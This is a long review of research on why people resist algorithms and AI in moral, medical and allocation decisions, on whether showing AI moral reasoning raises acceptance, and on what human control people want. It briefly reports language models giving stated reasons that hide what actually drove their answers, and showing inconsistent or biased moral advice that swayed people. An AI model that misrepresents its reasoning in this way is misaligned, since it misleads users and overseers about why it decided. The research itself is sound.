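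In the first study, workers under a free human decider placed 19 sliders correctly on average, compared with 28 for those under the computer. The researchers suggest that people who expected to do badly hoped a human would show mercy. The prospect of mercy might also have led people to try less hard. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because workers knew who their decider would be before they started.

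Either way, workers had little reason to expect a human to treat them differently. They valued the possibility of an exception, but nothing in the deciders' behaviour suggests that discretion made the divisions fairer or kinder. A bank customer or a prisoner who asks for a human decider could make the same mistake.

By contrast, most students in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment preferred an algorithm based on many people's views of fairness to a human who was free to decide. The computer in the slider experiment applied one unknown rule to everyone. People may mind an algorithm's lack of freedom less when its rules already allow for differences between cases, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

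### Patients who think they are exceptions

The patient whose insurer refused her drug might accept that the program is right about most people and still believe it is wrong about her. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) argue that people resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is special about their own case, a worry they call "uniqueness neglect".

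Across several experiments, people who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more, and the worry statistically accounted for the resistance. These findings are correlations, like the mediation analyses of perceived mind, so Longoni and colleagues also varied the situation. The resistance disappeared when they presented the AI's care as personalised, when people were considering care for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

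The result about other people's care is especially informative because people who objected to medical AI as such, or who believed that computers are generally inaccurate, should have objected to its use for others as well as for themselves.

The worry is sometimes justified. A program that is right about 90% of patients can be much less accurate for those with a rare condition that its data do not cover. Patients with such a condition have good reason to discount the 90% figure, but merely feeling unusual is not a good reason to do so. A human doctor might also overlook the condition.

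Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge give another reason for the resistance in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. People find algorithms hard to understand, and they overestimate how well they understand the way human doctors decide.

### Does better accuracy outweigh the worry?

Longoni and colleagues' 2019 paper led to a dispute about how strong the resistance is. In three of the experiments, participants compared two providers of a skin cancer screening, an emergency assessment or pacemaker surgery. They rated their preference from 1 to 7, with anything above 4 favouring the second provider. Longoni and colleagues emphasised that people preferred a better provider less strongly when it was an AI than when it was another human.

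Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that people still preferred the AI whenever it performed better. Average preference ranged from 4.64 to 5.25 when the AI was slightly better and from 5.48 to 5.97 when it was much better. Accuracy affected preference two to three times as much as whether the second provider was human or AI.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020). They agreed that people weigh the use of AI against other things and said that they had never claimed otherwise. They cited an experiment in which people chose between providers that differed in type (human or robot), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). Type affected their choices most, closely followed by accuracy.

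That order partly reflects the options participants were given. Accuracy varied by only six percentage points, and it would probably have counted for more if one provider had been right 60% of the time and another 95%. Participants also differed greatly in the value they put on having a robot instead of a human, which averaged −29.8 with a standard deviation of 52.2. If those values follow a bell curve, about 28% of participants preferred the robot when accuracy and price were equal.

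The two sides therefore agreed on the main point, but the misunderstanding had already spread. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) wrote in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* that they knew of more than 25 articles citing the 2019 paper. None mentioned that people preferred the AI when it was more accurate, and a few cited the paper as evidence of the opposite. Pezzo and Beckstead also noted that people who feel unusual might doubt that an accuracy figure applies to them and so be less persuaded by better accuracy.

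University of Michigan Health's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes a survey in which people were more likely to choose a medical AI if they had read that its developers trained it on representative, high-quality data. This information may help because it gives patients some reason to think that the AI has learned from people like them.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations are easiest to compare through the changes that each predicts would reduce the objection.

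| What people may object to | A change that should help | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm maximises | An AI adviser follows a moral rule instead | People still trusted it less than a human with the same advice |
| The algorithm cannot make exceptions | The human cannot afford to make exceptions either | Workers no longer clearly preferred the human |
| The algorithm overlooks what is unique about a person | The AI's care seems personalised | Resistance to medical AI disappeared |

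In the slider experiment, most workers who expressed a preference wanted a human who was free to decide, even though the computer did not maximise anything. An objection to maximising therefore cannot easily explain their preference. A concern that algorithms neglect people's uniqueness does not explain it well either, because the human saw only the workers' earnings and which of them had been lucky.

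People do not seem to like discretion in general, since in the bomb dilemma they most trusted the adviser who never made an exception. They may want deciders to be free to make exceptions that show mercy, but not exceptions that do harm. In the slider experiment, a worker could hope that a human would depart from the rule out of kindness, whereas in the bomb dilemma the adviser who responded to the number of lives departed from a rule against killing. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of exception.

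Neglect of uniqueness cannot explain why participants in Bigman and Gray's studies objected to machines that decided about a stranger's surgery or parole, since Longoni and colleagues found no resistance when people considered someone else's care. Most of the medical choices in Longoni and colleagues' studies were also less about morality than about which provider would be more accurate.

The evidence for the three explanations has different strengths. Dietvorst and Bartels randomly assigned many people to read about maximising, but their participants only imagined switching insurers. Workers in the slider experiment paid for their choices, but there were few of them. Longoni and colleagues tested uniqueness in several ways, though only in medicine. Each explanation probably accounts for some of the aversion in the setting where it was studied, but none is likely to account for all of it.

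A design change that addresses one complaint can make another worse. The insurer could prevent its program from withdrawing a drug already promised to a patient, however many years of life the money would buy elsewhere. This rule would limit maximising, but it would also make the program even less able to make exceptions. If the insurer instead let the program consider every detail of a case, the program could make exceptions, but patients would find it harder to predict its decisions.

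### Language models that can weigh context

Language models are less like a rigid calculator than the programs in these experiments. If its developer allows it, a language model can ask a patient about her circumstances, take them into account and suggest an exception. People who object to algorithms mainly because they are rigid or neglect the individual should therefore object less to a language model.

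Some findings about medical advice suggest that people's objections depend partly on knowing that AI was involved. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing its source. They found the AI's answers more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. In a Duke University survey of 1,455 people, which Digital Health Insights also describes, patients preferred replies drafted by AI but were slightly less satisfied when they learned that AI was involved.

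People in these studies evidently did not find the AI's answers too impersonal. Their satisfaction dropped slightly when they learned about the AI, which suggests that some objection remains even when people like what they read. But the participants only rated text and did not have to let the AI decide anything. They also trusted wrong answers, so an answer can seem suited to a patient and still be wrong for that patient.

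There is less evidence on moral advice. Myers and Everett describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which people read ChatGPT's advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. The advice influenced their judgements just as much when the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT as when they attributed it to a human adviser. But people can be open to a chatbot's argument without wanting the chatbot to make the decision. Myers and Everett also avoided making their own AI advisers look like ChatGPT, so their findings may not apply to the chatbots people now use.

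A language model given discretion may also respond to irrelevant details, a risk that a fixed rule avoids. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women in a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 changed its choice in a way that its stated principle did not allow. In the bomb dilemma, the least trusted adviser was the one who changed their answer when James became Julie. People who compared a model's decisions in similar cases might lose trust in it for the same reason, and they would be right to, because such a model is not using its discretion well.

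## Does showing an AI's moral reasoning make people accept it?

People are much more likely to choose an AI's moral advice once they have read it, but its reasons may not be what persuades them. In two sets of experiments, a recommendation without reasons shifted people's moral judgements about as much as one with reasons. In a smaller experiment, however, reasons made a large difference. All of this research is about advice, so it doesn't show whether people would let an AI make the decision, which is what Bigman and Gray's participants objected to.

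A common explanation for people's aversion to algorithms making moral decisions is that they cannot see how the algorithms decide. In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. A court sentenced him to six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary, so he could not find out how it had calculated his rating.

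If opacity causes the aversion, showing an AI's reasoning should reduce it. But opacity is probably not the only cause, since workers in the slider experiment paid to have a human with discretion decide even though they had no reason to fear a biased algorithm. Explanations also raise stated trust only slightly in non-moral tasks, so there is little reason to expect a large effect here.

### Human deciders are opaque too

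Judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain their decisions either, but this seems to bother people less. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. They asked 1,199 people to rate how well they understood a decision-maker's method, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some gave a rating straight away, while others first had to explain the method in detail.

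| Decision | Decider | Rating given straight away | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant reoffend? | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good is a job applicant's video interview? | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Does a scan show disease? | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the method made people less sure that they understood it, especially when a human made the decision. The difference in confidence, which was higher for the judge than for the algorithm, shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19.

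Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people imagine how they would decide and assume that another human does the same. To test this, they told some of 400 participants that ordinary people are good at estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and the others that ordinary people are bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of judges higher than the second group did (4.64 against 3.76), but the two groups rated their understanding of the algorithm about the same (3.96 against 3.99).

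A further experiment linked this false sense of understanding to greater trust in human decisions. Cadario and colleagues found something similar about doctors in experiments with 2,699 people. People may therefore object to opaque algorithms partly because they compare them with humans who only seem transparent. Telling people more about the algorithm could narrow the difference, but so could showing them how little they know about the judge.

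Bonezzi and colleagues ask whether society holds algorithms to an unfairly high standard of transparency, since algorithms are often more accurate than the people they replace. The science writer Emma Young replies that a lot depends on whether algorithms really are more accurate. She thinks clear evidence of this in hiring, healthcare and punishment would do more to convince a sceptical public.

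In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want an algorithm to be interpretable as a means to something else, such as making sure that its decisions are justified or do not discriminate, and that they can often check these things in other ways. If she is right, insisting on interpretability could make people distrust a system that has passed every test of fairness.

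This argument works better for scans than for moral advice. A hospital can compare an algorithm's diagnoses with what later happens to patients, but nobody can look up the right answer to a moral dilemma, so people judging moral advice have to rely much more on the reasons for it.

Offering transparency can also give people unfounded confidence. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024), people who believed they could look up an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it better, even if they never read the explanation. This feeling could then lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

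### GPT-4 against a newspaper's ethicist

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how people respond when they can read an AI's moral reasoning. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. GPT-4 answered the same letters, with one of Appiah's replies as an example so that differences in style would matter less. The researchers used only letters published after GPT-4's release, to keep Appiah's answers out of its training data.

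In a pilot study, researchers asked 18 ethics experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 69 business students and 100 online participants to judge GPT-4's and Appiah's replies without knowing who had written them. All but one of the experts responded. People who rated replies one at a time found GPT-4's about as useful as Appiah's. People who saw both replies chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The online participants chose it in 59.6% of cases, the experts in 55.5% and the students in 51.3%, but only the online participants' preference was statistically clear.

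For the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 642 people into three groups and showed each person five letters.

| What participants saw | What the researchers asked | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| The letter and both replies, with the authors named | Which reply was more useful to the reader | 53.2% | 46.8% |
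| The letter and both replies, with the authors hidden | Which reply was more useful to the reader | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Support for the human was 19 points lower among people who had read the replies and knew who wrote them than in the first group. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop may come from a change of question. The first group said whose advice they wanted, whereas the other two groups judged which reply was more useful. Someone could find GPT-4's reply more useful and still prefer to take a personal problem to a human, so the drop alone doesn't show that GPT-4's reasoning won people over.

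Even with identical questions, the experiment could not have isolated the effect of reasoning, because nobody saw a recommendation without reasons. Participants who read the replies saw the recommendations, the reasons and the quality of the writing all at once.

For four of the 20 letters, people chose GPT-4 less often after seeing its advice. These letters tended to be about less emotional matters, such as whether to move unattended beach gear. Appiah had clearly told the readers what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

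The last two groups are easier to compare because they read the same replies and answered the same question. Naming the authors reduced the AI's share by about 7 points. The usefulness ratings suggest this was at least partly because people thought more of a reply when they knew a human expert had written it. On a seven-point scale, Appiah's replies averaged about 4.9 with the authors hidden and 5.2 with them named, while GPT-4's went from about 5.0 to 4.9.

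Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people engage with the arguments before telling them which came from an AI, though they warn that this raises questions about manipulation. The approach might increase acceptance, but by withholding a fact that many people consider relevant.

### Liking a judgement and guessing its author

Other studies have found that people think highly of AI's moral reasoning when they don't know its source. Meincke and colleagues describe one of them, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025). People rated GPT-4o's advice as more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of humans, and they also preferred it to Appiah's. Kurt Gray co-wrote the study, and his earlier work with Bigman was about decisions rather than advice.

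GPT-4 did similarly well in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and Fernandes, 2024), where adults who did not know the source rated its moral evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than those of humans. However, the humans were university students, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they could not separate the effect of the advice itself from the effect of its smooth writing.

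In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) examined how people's guesses about who wrote an answer relate to whether they agree with it. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were moral dilemmas, including "personal" ones in which the reader would have to harm someone directly, such as by pushing a person off a bridge to save five others.

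Another 230 people read some of the answers. For each one, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the judgement and the reasons. They received a small payment for every correct guess. In the two main versions of the experiment, they guessed correctly 64% and 71% of the time.

People agreed more with the human answers in scenarios with no moral content, and more with the AI's answers in the personal dilemmas. But in every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had. They seem to have liked many of the AI's answers to the hardest dilemmas while assuming that a human wrote them.

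This pattern doesn't prove that believing an AI wrote something makes people reject it. Garcia and colleagues did not control what people believed, so people may have disliked an answer first and then concluded that an AI wrote it. The experiment by Meincke and colleagues is better evidence of cause because they randomly chose who would see the authors' names.

People's reactions to the wording of the answers suggest that they have a stereotype of AI reasoning. In the version where the researchers made the AI's answers shorter and less polished, people took words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of AI. They also tended to disagree with answers that used the language of costs and benefits. Yet the models' answers were no more favorable than humans' to sacrificing one person for several, and the newer model's were less favorable in personal dilemmas. Since most people reject such sacrifices,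 they may have agreed with the newer model because of its verdicts rather than its reasoning. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and all these results need repeating with current models.

### Taking the reasons out

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested whether reasons matter by giving some people advice with an argument and others only the recommendation. The study analysed answers from 1,269 people, who first read advice for or against pushing the stranger in the bridge dilemma. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. The table shows how many people then thought it right to push.

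| Adviser | Reasons given? | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The differences were slightly smaller with reasons than without, though chance could explain that. If the reasons had persuaded people, the differences would have been larger. Reasons did make the advice seem more plausible. People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6 on average with reasons and 3.49 without.

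Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice in a dilemma because it relieves them of a painful choice, and that they justify following it afterwards. This fits the donation experiments, in which people gladly handed an awkward decision to an AI. But the bridge dilemma is strange, and participants had nothing at stake, so advice may influence people less when a choice affects their own lives.

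Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary problems. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the unselfish one).

In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK received advice written by GPT-4o. The advice influenced them equally whether they believed it came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a PhD, although they considered the philosopher more reliable. In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI adviser their own questions. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the AI to give useless answers. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the AI recommended daily interpretive dance and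 at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this adviser far lower than the good one, but its later moral advice shifted their judgements just as much.

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons the AI gave for its recommendation, which was always the selfish option. The AI gave sensible reasons, absurd ones (such as the claim that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated), or no reasons, only a neutral summary of the problem to keep the length similar.

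Sensible reasons did not shift people's answers significantly more than no reasons. Across these two groups, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9, towards the selfish option. The group without reasons moved 6.9 points, which implies that the group with sensible reasons moved roughly 10, so we can't rule out a small benefit. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people 6.9 points away from the selfish option, which the researchers had not predicted.

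Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow an AI's moral advice if it "seems good enough". On this account, people look for obvious faults in the AI's reasoning but don't weigh it carefully. An AI could then lose acceptance by showing bad reasoning without gaining much by showing good reasoning.

### An experiment in which reasons mattered

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion. They adapted Solomon Asch's classic experiment on whether people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. In their study, 165 participants in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas. For 12 of these, the researchers scripted answers that went against commonly accepted morality.

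One group of participants heard the scripted answers on a video call from six actors posing as other participants. Two groups heard them in robotic-voice recordings that they believed came from an AI. One of these groups heard only the answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification for each, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group heard no answers.

Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as the distance between people's answers and a reference answer, so lower scores mean more conformity. The average was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the group of six people. Giving reasons increased conformity by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, and brought the AI's influence close to the group's.

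Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that many people agreed aloud just to fit in. In the group that heard the AI's reasons, only 2.6% differed, so those who followed this AI apparently believed the answers they gave aloud.

These results are less secure than those of Krügel and colleagues or Landes and colleagues. The experimental groups had only about 40 people each. The paper measures conformity to the advice by closeness to reference answers taken from the control group, which heard no advice, so it is hard to be sure what the scores mean. The AI that gave reasons also spoke for longer, whereas Landes and colleagues kept the length of the advice similar.

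The conflict may still be real. In interviews, several people who heard only bare answers dismissed the AI as badly trained, while some who heard reasons thought it knew a lot about ethics. If people look mainly for signs that something has gone wrong, a shocking answer without a reason could be one, and giving a respectable principle as the reason could remove that sign. The suggestion to sell a laptop to the highest bidder is less shocking, so it may need no defence.

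This would not explain why advice to push a stranger off a bridge was so persuasive even without reasons, since most people normally think pushing is wrong. A better test would use the same dilemmas throughout and vary both how shocking the advice is and whether it comes with reasons.

### Do people have good reason to accept the advice?

Landes and colleagues point out that a person can accept moral advice either by thinking about the reasons and finding them convincing, or by deferring to the adviser. Deferring is often sensible, as when most people believe physicists about exotic states of matter without checking. But many philosophers think deferring is worse in ethics, because someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so does not understand why it would be wrong, and will be no better prepared for the next moral question.

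If people follow recommendations without reasons as readily as those with reasons, much of their acceptance is deference. Showing the reasoning lets them evaluate it but does not ensure that they will. Someone who mainly cares about results might reply that deference is harmless as long as the advice is good, and there is some evidence that AI advice can be good. The experts in the pilot study by Meincke and colleagues found GPT-4's replies about as useful as a professional ethicist's. However, there were only 17 experts, and they judged how useful the advice was rather than whether it was right.

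In December 2022, Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT, in several different wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. In their 2023 study, people read ChatGPT's advice and the arguments for it. Of those who read advice in favour, 63% thought it right to push a stranger to save the five, compared with 25% of those who read advice against. If the question has a right answer, ChatGPT led one of these groups away from it. According to Venerina and colleagues, participants also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

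A later version of ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and declined to take sides, but less obvious inconsistencies lasted longer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". A model with this tendency might answer "no" both to "Should I tell my friend?" and to "Should I keep it from my friend?", and give sensible reasons each time. Someone who asks only one of the two questions would see nothing wrong. The stated reasons may also leave out what actually determined the answer, as the tests with planted hints showed.

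In *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) reports that Hadi Hosseini and colleagues at Penn State asked several chatbots which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependants, health and drinking habits. The researchers compared the chatbots' choices with those of hundreds of people in earlier studies. The chatbots tended to focus heavily on one factor, such as drinking, while people balanced several. Even when the chatbots could choose to flip a coin, they almost always picked a patient.

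Differing from the public is not necessarily a mistake, since the people in the earlier studies had no specified medical training. Hosseini also suggests that people may choose the coin to avoid responsibility, rather than because they recognise that two patients have equal claims. But a fixed preference can have harsh effects if one model makes every decision. Suppose the patients in each of 100 pairs differ only slightly in how much they drink, and 60% of doctors would favour the lighter drinker. If a different doctor decided each case, about 40 of the heavier drinkers would get a kidney, whereas none would if a model always favoured the lighter drinker.

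A doctor who consults such a model would also get an equally firm answer whether the choice was clear or nearly tied. Adding the model's reasons might make this worse. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which answers were correct. A well-written case for one patient could easily hide how strong the case was for the other.

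## How much human control do people want, and does it do what they expect?

In surveys from 2026, very few people want AI to have the final say over jobs, loans or parole. In forecasting experiments, however, many people accept an algorithm once they have even a little control over it. People who can overrule an accurate system often make its results worse.

### Four kinds of control

People who ask for human control may want any of four things, which the loan example can illustrate.

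| What people may want | How the bank could provide it |
|---|---|
| A human decides | A loan officer reads the program's score and then makes the decision |
| A human can adjust the result | The officer can raise or lower the score by up to three points |
| A human can veto the result | The officer can cancel a refusal before the bank sends it |
| A human is answerable | A named manager has to justify the refusal and takes the blame if it was wrong |

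A bank can provide one of these without the others. A manager may be accountable for thousands of automatic refusals without having decided any of them. An officer who can add three points to a score could not have helped the applicant in the earlier example, who scored 4 and needed 10.

Who has control also matters. In most experiments on the subject, participants use an algorithm for their own benefit and control it themselves. Loan applicants and prisoners must rely on an official to control it, so when they ask for human control, they are partly asking to trust a person rather than a program.

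### A little room to adjust

The best-known experiments on adjustment are about forecasting, not moral decisions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a maths test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they knew that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Most of them had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own before they started.

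| Study | What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 32% |
| | Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second | Nothing | 47% |
| | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, even though two percentiles can hardly correct a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. Those who could adjust the forecasts by up to ten percentiles moved them by only five on average.

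In the third study, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who used only their own judgement, 20.3 for those who could adjust the model freely, 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to ten percentiles, and 18.2 for those who used it unchanged. The last two figures are too close to tell apart.

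Limited adjustment therefore helped mainly because it led more people to use the model. We can estimate the effect by combining these errors with the choices in the first study. If 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest rely on their own forecasts, the average error is about 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use the model with small adjustments, the average error falls to about 19.5. It would be lower still if everyone accepted the model's forecasts unchanged, but most people refused that option.

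Control also affected trust. People who could adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied and had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. The model itself gave the first group no better reason to trust it, because it was the same for everyone. However, the second group had made no forecasts in the first round, so they had not seen how large their own errors were.

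People also want to adjust forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an earlier participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by five percentiles raised the share who chose the human's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%.

### Adjustment against transparency

People might want to adjust a model because they can't see how it works. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) with 280 people who forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model added up separate contributions from six inputs, so a set of charts, one for each input, accurately showed the whole calculation. Half the participants saw the charts, and the researchers separately varied how far people could adjust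 the model's forecasts.

Among the 180 people who had to choose whether to use the model, being allowed to adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose it from 51% to 74%. The charts made no significant difference. Of those who saw them, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. The sample was small, so the charts could have had a true effect anywhere from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Participants also saw the charts before making any forecasts, and Bohlen and colleagues did not check whether they had studied them. The experiment is good evidence that letting people adjust a model's forecasts makes them more likely to use it, but not that transparency has no effect.

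Participants' forecasts were off by an average of 128 bikes when they could not change the model's forecasts, 110 when they could change them by up to 50, and 100 when they could change them freely. The model alone was off by about 80. The group with unlimited freedom may have done best of the three only because everyone in it saw the model's forecasts, while about a quarter of the people with limited freedom had chosen to work without the model. Sixty-eight participants did beat the model, however, and all but one of them had access to its forecasts.

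### The final say, at a price

People value having the final say less when keeping it means giving up a better result. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments in which people compared an algorithm with a human expert. The algorithm and the expert each either left the participant the final say or acted automatically, and each offered either a better or a worse result. The abstract gives 841 participants, but the three samples in the paper add up to 631.

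Two experiments were about investing, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. The third was about finding a date, with matches that were 75% or 95% accurate. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

| Experiment | Shift towards the algorithm when it offered a better result | Shift when it left people the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary investment (211 people) | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
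| Investment of a real £1 (210 people) | 2.0 points | No significant shift |
| Imaginary dating service (210 people) | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

People would give up control over an investment for a higher return, but with a date they valued control slightly more than accuracy. When a human matchmaker and an algorithm offered the same amount of control, people leaned slightly towards the human (3.1, where 4 is neutral). When only the algorithm let them make the final decision, they clearly preferred the algorithm (5.6).

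Schaap and colleagues suggest that control matters more where success is hard to define and the decision touches on a person's identity. That is plausible, but a sevenfold difference in returns is much bigger than the difference between 75% and 95% accuracy. The stakes in the real investment were also low, since the better return was worth only 18 pence more than the worse one.

None of these seven main experiments tested a moral decision. They show that people forecasting test results for a small bonus can be satisfied with a token power to adjust an algorithm's forecasts. We can't tell from this whether people would accept a program that sets prison sentences because a judge could change each one by a week. The nearest evidence is that Bigman and Gray's participants preferred a doctor who decides with a machine's advice, but in that case the doctor still makes the whole decision.

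### Someone to answer for the result

People may also want a human involved so that they have someone to blame. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that as robots do more, people will more often want to punish somebody for a harm and find nobody who deserves it. When someone suffers a wrong, people want to punish whoever deserves it, but a robot cannot deserve punishment. Its makers and users often don't deserve it either, if they neither intended the harm nor could have foreseen it.

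The law can deal with compensation more easily than punishment, because it can make a manufacturer pay without proof that anyone was at fault. Punishment normally requires fault. Danaher worries that people will look for scapegoats, or lose confidence in a legal system that offers them no culprit.

One objection is that someone usually chose to use the machine. A parole board that adopts a program without testing it is negligent, and its members can deserve blame. The gap remains only where everyone took reasonable care, as already happens in many ordinary accidents. Danaher himself argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that such gaps can be welcome, because they spare people responsibility for choices in which every option is terrible. The participants who handed a donation decision to an AI seem to have wanted that relief, but it does not console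 the people such decisions harm.

Experiments suggest that people still assign some blame to machines, but that a human's involvement changes how they divide it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, people blamed that one more. When both had, people blamed the machine less than the human.

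The division of labour also affects who gets the credit. *The impact of human-AI collaboration types on consumer evaluation and usage intention* (Yue and Li, 2023) compared products in which AI does the main task, such as self-driving cars, with products in which it assists, such as systems that help drivers avoid collisions. People who expected a good outcome preferred the AI to lead, and those who expected a bad one preferred it to assist. In an experiment with ChatGPT, the credit or blame that people gave the AI statistically accounted for this pattern. The study measured how people rated products and whether they would use them, so it provides little evidence about whom people would want to punish.

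A nominal human controller can also be blamed for something they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person who signs off on hundreds of automated decisions a day may satisfy the public's wish for someone to be accountable but have no real power over the results.

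### What people tell pollsters

The most detailed recent survey on who should decide comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University researchers. They questioned 5,154 US adults online in July 2026, using quotas and weights to make the sample resemble the population. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make "the final call without human supervision" about who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI in it at all.

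Many people want more control than a veto over AI's decisions. Only 34% of survey respondents would allow AI to assist with hiring if it didn't make the final decision, and 26% would allow it to assist with parole. Bigman and Gray's participants were far more open to a machine's advice, but they were considering a specific case, while the survey respondents had to imagine the system themselves.

The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports an even broader demand for human control. The institute, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed 1,344 US adults in November 2026 and found that 85% "want AI to be subservient to humans", up from 80% in 2021. This view concerns the general relationship between people and AI, so the figure doesn't show that 85% of Americans object to machines making moral decisions. Someone could want AI to be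 subservient and still let a program decide parole cases, provided that humans had given it the job and could take it back.

A Russian survey asked more directly about morality. *Nikakoy morali* ("No morality", Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026) reports that the pollster VCIOM found in July 2026 that 33% of Russians do not believe AI will be able to make decisions based on ethics and morality, and only 6% think it can. The article does not give the sample size. It also quotes a VCIOM expert saying that eight in ten people doubt AI's ability to act ethically, which does not match the 33%, so the figures may be unreliable.

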